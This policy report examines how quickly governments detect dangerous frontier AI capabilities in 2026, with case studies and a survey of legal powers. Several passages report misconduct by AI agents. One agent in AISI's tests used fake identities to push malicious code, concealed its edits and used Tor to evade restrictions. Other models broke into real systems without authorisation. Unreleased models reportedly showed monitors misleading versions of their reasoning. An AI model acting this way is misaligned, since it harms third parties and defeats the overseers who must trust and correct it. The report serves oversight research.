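The gap can disappear on broader measures. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above GPT-6 Astra on a general index of ability compiled by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. But GPT-6 Astra solved AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, in every completed run, while Kimi never did. A regulator relying on the general index would conclude that China had caught up, but one relying on Zero Energy would see a wide American lead.

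All the leading open-weight models in these comparisons are Chinese, so the results are also the best available measure of the gap in hacking ability between the United States and China. CAISI plots American and Chinese models on a common scale, but its assessment of Kimi K3 includes no estimate of the lag in months. CAISI placed Kimi K3 on that scale using only ExploitBench, so its position is less certain than those of the other models. The comparisons don't cover models that Chinese companies or the Chinese state may have but have not released.

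The gap may be short partly because of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. It also argues that Kimi K3's weakness at hacking fits the accusation. If followers depend on distillation, leaders could lengthen the gap by restricting access to their best models.

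### Release dates and the real gap

Counting from release to release can give the wrong follower gap, because companies have a model for some time before they release it. If M is the measured gap and G the real one, then

M = G + d₂ − d₁,

where d₁ is the time the leader keeps its model before release and d₂ the time the follower keeps its own. Suppose the leader waits three months and the follower one. A measured gap of five months then means a real gap of seven. A regulator with access to the leader's internal models could use all seven months, while one who first sees the model at release would have only four before the follower has the same ability.

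### The gap between the leading American companies

The gap between the leading American companies is much shorter. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. Anthropic's model was somewhat stronger in AISI's tests, completing The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three for OpenAI's. But a regulator that needed even two months to respond to the first model would have faced the second before finishing its response.

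The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, also shows the companies close together. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, so the top score had risen by about 16 points in a little over a year. At that pace, a two-point lead equals six to eight weeks of progress. In November the companies' next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, took the top two places.

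Which developer leads also depends on the subject. OpenAI was ahead in mathematics, but in software engineering Fable 5.1 scored 167 and GPT-6 Astra scored 164. A regulator who watched only the company with the best overall score could miss a dangerous ability that appeared first at its rival.

Six to eight weeks is long enough to run an evaluation but leaves little time for anything else. METR says that measuring one model's time horizon usually takes at least one to two weeks. METR (2026) recorded its findings on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, and they became public on 9 November, almost seven weeks later. Anthropic knew them sooner, but a rival's regulator or an outside expert would have had to wait.

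### How far published research lags behind

Officials who rely on academic papers may be further behind still. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that tested language models. It compared each tested model's score on the Epoch index with that of the best model publicly available at the time of the test. The median paper's model was 10.45 points below the best, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

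At the recent pace, 10.45 points is about eight or nine months of progress. That is longer than the gap AISI reports for open-weight models, so officials could be reading about models weaker than those anyone can download. Some of the 10.45-point gap comes from researchers choosing a cheaper model when the same company already offered a stronger one.

The figure is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers available in full gave their test dates. Gringras and Salahshoor estimated the date for most of the others. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or about three months. These papers may come from more careful researchers, so the typical gap could lie anywhere between 3.52 points and the earlier figure.

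The audit estimated that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Only about one in five full papers on reasoning models reported whether the researchers had turned the reasoning on. An official who reads that "AI" can't do something may be unable to tell which model failed, when, or whether the researchers had used its full ability. However, testing a weaker model does not make a paper's conclusions wrong, and the audit mostly covers fields such as medicine, law and education instead of dangerous capabilities.

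## Cases from 2026: what governments learned, and when

Officials who test models themselves can learn of a new ability long before anyone publishes a paper on it. In 2026, some governments got powerful models early and tested them within days. They could do this only because developers gave them access, and governments without access had to rely on announcements and other people's tests. The table gives dates for seven cases from that year. An empty cell means the accounts below don't show that the government knew before the public did.

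| Case | Existed | Developer knew | US government | UK government | EU bodies | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability | Before 7 April | Before 7 April | | Published tests on 13 April | Still no access on 6 May | 7 April |
| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | | | | 9 September |
| Attacks by agents during AISI's tests | 25–28 July | By 4 August | | Knew on 28 July | | 4 August |
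| False tip to Philadelphia police | July | Within about two months | City police told after about two months | | | 9 October |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | By early September | By early September | Worked with Anthropic on access | No tests before release | | Early September |
| Much stronger internal models | By 24 November | By 24 November | | | | 24 November |
| Weaknesses in cryptography | Months before December | Months before December | Told "promptly" | | | 2 December |

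These accounts are vaguest about when a model gained an ability. The three incidents have start dates because someone could trace what the agents had done. For each ability, the accounts give only a date by which the model already had it, so the full delay before detection could be weeks or many months.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would give Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because the model's skill at finding software flaws could make large cyberattacks more likely. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that 12 American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, were the core group of recipients. Another 40 organisations, which Anthropic did not name, received the model.

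AISI published its test results within six days of the announcement. Two days later, the British government sent business leaders an open letter about the risk and what to do about it. Farrell (2026) comments in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* that few governments have responded this fast to a development in frontier AI. But the letter only gave advice, and Anthropic had decided for itself who could use the model.

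It is less clear when American officials first learned of the model. Farrell wrote on 24 April that the White House was reportedly seeking access for government agencies, although the US had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. Earlier warnings about AI had not changed the White House's hands-off approach. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the company's announcement led it to rethink that approach, and the administration went on to arrange voluntary evaluations by CAISI and to consider mandatory reviews of all new models.

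European officials had much less information. Of the eight national cybersecurity agencies whose officials spoke to Politico, only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic. Those talks gave the BSI some insight into how the model worked but no chance to test it. On 6 May, a month after the announcement, the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, confirmed to members of the European Parliament that her office's talks with Anthropic had not led to access either. Anthropic also declined a meeting with members of the Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

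According to LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, OpenAI offered the European Commission a new model that could find software flaws, and Politico reported on 11 May that the two sides were in talks. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led the discussions for OpenAI, said the company had also begun contacting member states.

Competition therefore helped the Commission in one respect, by giving OpenAI a reason to offer access to its model when Anthropic had not. Testing OpenAI's model might also have given officials a rough idea of what Mythos Preview could do, because AISI had found GPT-5.5 nearly as good at hacking. But AISI needed access to both companies' models to make that comparison.

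The Europeans knew something of the danger. Anyone could read Anthropic's announcement and AISI's results, and Sioli told the Parliament that her office's own analysis had found significant capabilities. But they could not check the claims or look for abilities that nobody had mentioned. If Anthropic had not announced the model, they might not have known that there was anything to ask for.

Governments also had little time. In the week after AISI published its first results, OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which Farrell calls similarly capable and much less restricted. The follower gap, measured from the first model's announcement to this one, was less than two weeks. The Commission was still asking for access to the first model when several of OpenAI's models were already in use.

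### Attacks during AISI's own tests

The fastest detection in the table happened on a government's own computers. In late July, AISI was comparing two of its cyber ranges and ran seven models a total of 122 times, with internet access and with the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. It wanted to measure what a capable attacker, who would also have internet access, could do with the models.

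Some of the agents used that access against real people. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

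AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions in 10 of the 122 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The actions began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour. AISI told the public a week later.

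These times are excellent, but they depended partly on luck. The alarm came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no system for watching the tests as they ran. The agent was using Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub, which hosted the project. If it had found another way, the alarm might have come later. The attack failed because a human maintainer rejected the code. AISI could also act within an hour because it owned the computers, an advantage a regulator would not have with a model in a company's data centre.

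The incident is weaker evidence about how models behave in ordinary use. In several runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. AISI had not told the agents to stay off real websites, and it can't say how far they believed they were in a fictional exercise. But some agents went beyond the scope even with the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports a different doubt, that developers might be using such incidents to show off their new tools. That explanation fits AISI poorly, because it sells no models and had to admit its own mistakes.

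Understanding the incident took much longer than stopping it. Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on 23 October, almost three months after the alarm. A regulator that had waited for this study before deciding what to do about Mythos 5 would have had to deal with that model's successor first.

### The pause in testing

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most evaluation work that week. It had tightened control of internet access, introduced live monitoring of tests, and reviewed how it designs them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped with the work.

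The pause in the most dangerous tests lasted about two months, as long as the recent gap of six to eight weeks between the leading American companies on Epoch AI's index. A second company could therefore have caught up with the first before the tests resumed. Developers kept working in the meantime, and in early September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it classed as having a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability.

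*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that AISI tested Astra in the week of the release. The results on AISI's hardest range came out only around the start of December, though AISI may have had them earlier and shared them within government.

A pause like this is hard to avoid when tests can cause the harm they are meant to reveal. Shevlane and colleagues had warned of this risk in 2023, and AISI would have been reckless to carry on testing unchanged. A regulator with a second, separately built test site could keep working while it repaired the first, provided the two did not have the same weakness.

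### Which government tests first

In September, AISI also lost access to some of the newest models. The US government had been taking more control over them for months. Over the summer, the administration banned the export of Anthropic's models after the Commerce Department became concerned that users could bypass their safeguards. It later restored access. In July, two people told CNBC that the administration had begun to dictate which organizations could use the latest frontier models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The administration had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

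In these cases, the export ban is the closest any government came to restricting a model because of a danger it had noticed. The ban limited who could use the model but left Anthropic free to use it in-house.

In early September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to a group of American organisations. It had not given the model to AISI beforehand, and Jones reports that this was the first time Anthropic had released a model without doing so. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners in the US and abroad.

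The likely reason became public on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna among the models concerned. The companies had launched all three on 22 September, so AISI could no longer test them before release.

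An American official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared their models with partners. The concern is reasonable, because a model that can break into networks becomes more dangerous as more people get access to it, and most of the companies' own systems are in the United States. But Britain then has to wait for an American review of unknown length. If that review took four weeks and AISI then needed one, AISI's results would arrive after five weeks instead of one, which would use up most of one company's six-week lead over another.

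If AISI never gets the model, the public also loses a second check. If CAISI and AISI each missed one dangerous model in five, and their misses were independent, together they would miss only one in 25. The benefit is smaller if they use similar tests, because they would then tend to miss the same models.

The dispute did not last long. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment. By 2 December, AISI had tested both GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra (Kovacs, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, 2026), so it had access to OpenAI's best public models again.

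AISI published results within six days in April but missed a release altogether in September, though its staff and methods had not become worse. Anthropic had given it the first model but withheld the second, apparently at the US government's request, and Britain had no say in either decision.

### Incidents that Anthropic found late

Anthropic's searches of its own records show how much a cooperative developer can overlook. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet. On 30 July, it reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real systems. In each, testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had connected it.

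In August, while collecting records to share with METR, Anthropic noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts. Among them it found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a real system in January. Anthropic, the model's developer, took about seven months to discover the break-in, and might have taken longer if it had not been preparing the records for an outsider.

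Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the far wider search that the company then ran. It first scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged, about 2% of the total. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

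On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described models that had exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic had briefed the White House and notified each agency. It described the real-world impact as minimal and the cases as much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

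In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The tip was marked as spam, so it did no known harm.

The police had the tip in their own system throughout those two months, but they had no reason to suspect that an AI model had written it. A government can therefore hold evidence of a dangerous model for a long time without learning anything from it, unless someone who knows what the model was doing explains it. Only Anthropic could have explained the tip, and it did not know what the model had done until it checked its records.

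On the day Anthropic published its report, President Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. This requirement can shorten the time between a developer finding an incident and officials learning of it, but it would not have prevented most of the seven-month delay in the Opus 4.6 case, because Anthropic had nothing to report until August.

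### Models that stay inside companies

More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones (Mills, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 24 November 2026). The sources said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that some of the most advanced ones hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors.

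Most of these sources are anonymous, and the article has no test results that an outsider could check. "Far more powerful" could mean many things. Still, there is public evidence that the companies' internal models are well ahead of the ones they have released. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to do for more than 150 years. Unreleased models also carried out the attack on Hugging Face. Neither company denied the report when Axios asked for comment. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company.

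Mills does not report what any government knew about these models. CAISI or AISI may have tested some of them in confidence. But the voluntary agreements developed around releases, and employees at both companies are now debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would remove the usual occasion for an outside test, while the company went on using the model for its own research. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

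Lawmakers have had trouble learning about internal models even after an attack. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that new details of how OpenAI's agents had cooperated before the Hugging Face attack were still emerging in August, and that members of Congress had demanded urgent action to understand what happened. By then the White House had announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but decided not to publish it, so outsiders could not check how it treats models that a company never plans to release.

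### Weaknesses in cryptography

Reporting worked better when the two companies found something that directly threatened national security. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company independently discovered mathematical flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that secure the internet. The US government announced the discoveries on 2 December. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the companies say they had "promptly reported" the flaws to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

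This is the clearest case in the table of a government learning about a dangerous ability before the public did. The companies noticed the ability before releasing the models. They voluntarily told officials, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

Outsiders cannot tell how prompt they were. The companies say only that they made the discoveries "in recent months", and they are withholding the exact timelines and their methods. They have good reason to withhold the methods, which could help attackers. But without the dates, outsiders cannot calculate the detection lag or find out which company was first and by how much. The follower gap may have been very short, since both companies made their discoveries within the same few months.

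The public warnings were also hard to interpret. On 2 December, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said that there was no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice the same day, the NSA alone called the findings "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both can be true if the danger is serious but still some time away.

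Anthropic had also published a paper on theoretical weaknesses in two newer algorithms designed to resist attack by quantum computers. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) explains that this finding was separate from the secret ones, but Anthropic's paper added to the confusion. Neither the companies nor the government has said which standards the secret findings affect, or whether they weaken those standards or break them. A week of online speculation followed, including fears that banks would be vulnerable within days.

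Officials outside the United States may have known little more than the public. The joint statement mentions no other government, though the companies or the US government could have told allies in confidence. British and European banks, hospitals and ministries also depend on widely used cryptography, so they would have had less time to prepare if only the US government had been warned.

The response will take months even for those who knew early. The government wants everyone to move to post-quantum cryptography, which rests on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems sooner. If other developers trail them by about four months, as some open-weight models do in hacking, someone else could find the same weaknesses before even these two companies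 have finished. Restricting a model might be quicker than replacing the world's cryptography, but it would not stop developers outside the restriction's reach.

### Cases that nobody has found

The table can only include cases that someone noticed and made public. This makes detection look faster than it is, especially for recent events.

Suppose two incidents happen on the first day of every month for a year. One comes to light the same day, and the other eight months later. On 31 December, people would know of all 12 quick cases but only the four slow ones from January to April. The average lag among these 16 cases would be two months, but the average for all 24 is four months. Any incidents that never came to light would be missing from the average however long anyone waited.

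For example, any such table made in July would have omitted the Opus 4.6 break-in. If a similar incident happened in September 2026 and took as long to find, it would come to light around April 2027.

Comparing two searches can give a rough estimate of how many cases both missed. If one search finds a cases, another finds b, and m cases appear in both, the estimated total is a × b / m. Anthropic's first search found three serious incidents and its later one found four, including the same three, so the estimated total is 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, all of which had been found. But the formula assumes that the two searches miss incidents independently, and both used AI to search the same company's records. Both searches would miss an incident that left no transcript, or one that the reviewing model consistently misread.

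Incidents are also easier to find than abilities. An agent that attacks someone leaves traces on other people's computers, and the victim may notice even if the developer doesn't. But if a model could help design a pathogen, there is no trace of that ability until someone asks for the help. AISI is checking its past evaluations for any behaviour like July's that it missed, but searching old transcripts can't reveal an ability the model never used.

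The table may be missing some successes. A company might tell a government about a dangerous model in confidence, and the two might deal with it without saying anything in public. The cryptography findings could have stayed confidential if officials had not issued a warning. The table therefore can't show how often governments fail to learn of a danger or learn of it in time.

The cases in this section also over-represent developers that look for problems and publish them. All seven involve Anthropic, OpenAI or both, and five involve Anthropic alone or mainly. This does not mean that Anthropic's models are the most dangerous. No case involves Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer, which could mean that nothing similar happened there, that nobody looked, or that the companies kept their findings to themselves.

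## Legal powers and testing capacity

In most of the 2026 cases, governments learned what developers chose to tell them. Some governments now have a legal right to more information, but most of these rights apply only when a model is released or after something has gone wrong.

| Rules | When the duty starts | Is testing compulsory? | Who defines the threshold? | Deadline for reporting a crossing |
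|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | When training passes 10²⁵ operations, or the developer knows it will | Yes, by the developer | The law for computing power, companies for capabilities | Two weeks for computing power, none for capabilities |
| California's SB 53 | Mostly at release, with quarterly summaries on internal use | Only as the company's own policy provides | The law for computing power, companies for capabilities | None for capabilities, 15 days for incidents |
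| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California | As in California | None for capabilities, 72 hours for incidents |
| US voluntary framework | Up to 30 days before release, if the developer agrees | No | The National Security Agency (NSA), in secret | None |
| US reporting rule (revoked January 2025) | Before training | No, but developers had to share their test results | The government, by computing power | Continuing reports |
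| UK | No duty | No | No legal threshold | None |
| China's 2023 rules | At release to the public | A security assessment for services that could sway public opinion | No threshold for dangerous capabilities | None |

These rules set fixed deadlines for telling a government about the size of a training run or about an incident, but none for telling it that a model has gained a dangerous ability.

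### The European Union

The EU has the earliest legal trigger now in force. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training uses more than 10²⁵ operations. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that level or learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the notice can arrive before training ends.

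But officials learn from the notice only that a model is large. Kumar and Manning forecast dozens of released models above the threshold, so officials can't treat each notice as a sign of danger. More efficient training will also let increasingly capable models stay below it.

The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act does not specify which capabilities are too dangerous. The accompanying code of practice calls for risk tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities", but, as Bello points out, each company sets its own. Signing the code is also voluntary.

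Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test a model itself and make a company restrict or withdraw the model. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sought access to Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, before these powers took effect, so it could not compel the developer to provide access.

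It is unclear how much the new powers would have helped. The Act applies to companies that place models on the EU market, wherever the companies are based. A developer that uses a model only in its American offices, or shares it only with American partners, could argue that the Act doesn't apply. Strict rules might encourage companies to keep their most dangerous models out of Europe, which would protect Europeans from some misuse but leave the AI Office knowing less about those models. On 28 October, almost three months after the powers took effect, Bello was still arguing that Europe needed a way to see the models it can't access.

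*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) suggests that enforcement could also be delayed because the AI Office shares it with national authorities and because AI agents make it harder to tell who is responsible. If one company builds a hacking agent on another company's model, officials may first have to settle whether the fault lies in the model or in the agent. The EU has also postponed its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in courts and schools, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

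### California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Any world-destroying capability would meet that definition.

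*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments before or when it releases a new model, so state officials may not learn of a danger until the day the public gets the model.

For internal models, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. If a company on the quarterly schedule discovers a dangerous ability at a random time, the summary will arrive about six and a half weeks later on average, and up to thirteen weeks later. The leading American companies have recently been six to eight weeks apart on Epoch AI's index, so a second company could have the ability before the state learns that the first has it.

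Incidents have shorter deadlines. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But three of the four kinds of critical incident require actual harm. Lawmakers narrowed some of these categories before the bill passed, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 would probably not qualify, because the known accounts mention no injuries or attempt to deceive Anthropic.

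The fourth kind of incident can give a warning before anyone is hurt. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. A company that found deception in such a test would not have to report it as an incident, though it might have to describe it in a later summary.

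New York's RAISE Act is similar but sets a shorter reporting deadline. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write further rules, including new reporting requirements. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

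The difference between 72 hours and 15 days matters less than it seems. Both periods start when the developer learns of the incident. Anthropic took about seven months to notice the Opus 4.6 break-in, and the 12-day difference is about 6% of that time.

The penalties are also small. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's maximum is $1 million, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. A company needs annual revenue of at least $500 million to count as large, and $1 million is 0.2% of that.

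### Checking what companies report

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objects that California has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their own policies. ARI expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, but lawmakers removed contractors from that protection. Companies often use outside specialists to test their models, so some of the people best placed to notice a problem may not be covered.

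*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), an assessment for the Carnegie Endowment, is more favourable to SB 53. It describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Because companies know the most about their models, the law leaves them to design their own precautions and publish the results, while public bodies check their claims. On this view, criticising SB 53 for failing to stop dangerous models is unfair, because lawmakers wrote it to find out how dangerous models are. The approach has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

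Singer and colleagues still think that California needs more capacity to evaluate models, must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and must respond to the possibility of AI fully automating AI research. These are large gaps for a law meant to detect danger, and automated research is the precursor that Barnett would treat as a reason to act first. Some of the writers have since joined organisations that the law regulates or that help administer it, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services.

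California Governor Gavin Newsom has signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that verify AI safety, and AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors and standards for their independence. According to CalMatters' summary, SB 813 gives the state until 1 January 2028 to take the first steps towards choosing and regulating the verification organisations. At AISI's estimated rate of one doubling every 4.7 months, AI's time horizon for hacking would double almost three times between early December 2026 and that deadline.

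On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to move faster (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Two months later, the state recommended compulsory independent testing and a power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Neither recommendation is law.

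The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the Office of Emergency Services to produce its first annual report on critical incidents by 1 January 2027. The figures will be anonymised and combined, so outsiders will learn only a little about how well the reporting works. They may learn how many incidents the office reviewed, but not which company was slow to report one.

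### The American federal government

President Biden's 2023 order on AI applied earlier in a model's development than any of these state laws. It required developers to tell the government about training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations, including planned ones, and to share their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. If it had stayed in force, officials would at least have known which very large models were coming, although a model's size does not show what it can do.

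The current system began with an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models for 30 days before release. Earlier drafts set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

Thirty days is enough for many computer-based tests, such as METR's time-horizon measurements. The laboratory trial of AI help with biology included eight weeks of practical work, which would have fit within 90 days but not 30.

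The August framework does not cover biology. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, describes it as a set of cybersecurity assessments. A model that could help design a pathogen but was unremarkable at hacking could pass without raising concern. However, CAISI can look for other dangers under its separate agreements with developers.

The order also calls for a classified benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. The NSA applies the benchmark and tells developers the result as it sees fit. heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* reports that a company can ask in advance whether a model it is working on is likely to qualify.

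This is the only current arrangement in the table in which a government defines a threshold by what models can do. A company can't reword a secret government test and would find it hard to train a model to score just below the threshold, but independent researchers can't check whether the test is any good. The NSA also needs access to a model to run the benchmark, and for an unreleased model that depends on the developer.

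The order expressly rules out using this system to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The government has some older powers, such as the export controls it used against Anthropic's models over the summer, but these don't cover in-house use.

The history of this framework also shows how long a government response can take in practice. Trump signed the order eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and officials finished the framework about nine weeks after that. By then OpenAI had a comparable model, the open-weight Kimi K3 had completed the same simulated attack as Mythos Preview, and testing such models was still voluntary in the United States.

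A further order on 29 September directs officials to call AI "Super Intelligence" and defines the term to cover everything "artificial intelligence" covers. Bello objects that researchers already use "superintelligence" for systems smarter than people in all areas. If officials use the word for every AI system, it can no longer mark the point where closer checks should begin. The change removes no existing safeguard, because no American rule in the table depended on the word, but it could make a future threshold harder to draft and explain.

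### Britain and China

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) states that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models, and that only new legislation could change that. AISI still tested Mythos Preview while the AI Office was asking for access. In April, AISI's skilled staff and good relations with developers proved more useful than a law whose enforcement powers had not yet begun. But in September, when the White House asked companies to hold back new models, British officials had no legal power to demand access to them.

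China's 2023 rules on generative AI miss a different set of models, those that companies have not released. The first draft covered these models, but Bello notes that the final version exempted them. A Chinese company can therefore develop and use a powerful model internally without having any duties under these rules, although the Chinese state may have other ways of finding out about it.

This exemption also limits what other governments can learn from China. Even if Chinese regulators shared everything that companies submit under the 2023 rules, the information would not cover internal models.

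### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

In both California and the EU, much depends on how a company words its own threshold. Anthropic, for example, conceded that Claude Opus 4.7 literally met its "significantly help" threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but it believed the model did not reach the intended level of risk. A month later, in May 2026, it rewrote the threshold.

Anthropic's reasoning is plausible. Almost any knowledgeable assistant could "significantly help" somebody with part of such a project, and companies wrote their first thresholds before they knew what the models would be like. A company that could never correct a badly worded threshold might have to impose burdensome restrictions on models that pose little danger.

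But the timing is awkward for a regulator, because the company changed the test after a model had arguably passed it. The same company would also have borne the burden of applying it. CeSIA, a French non-profit that Bello cites, concludes that a safety standard sets no real minimum if each company can lower it on its own.

SB 53 would not prevent a change like this. It requires a large developer to follow its published policy, but the developer can change that policy at any time and then has 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change. The state can fine a company for breaking its own rule, but not for replacing the rule first. Publication lets outsiders compare the two versions, and the law forbids materially false or misleading statements unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

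Company-set thresholds cause more problems when several developers have similar capabilities. Suppose two companies have equally capable models. One sets its danger threshold at "significant help" with weapons, while the other waits for evidence that a complete beginner could build a weapon. Only the first reports crossing its threshold, so officials might wrongly conclude that only its model is dangerous. The first company also bears the burden of stronger precautions alone, which gives it a reason to adopt its rival's looser wording.

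### Who experts think should set thresholds

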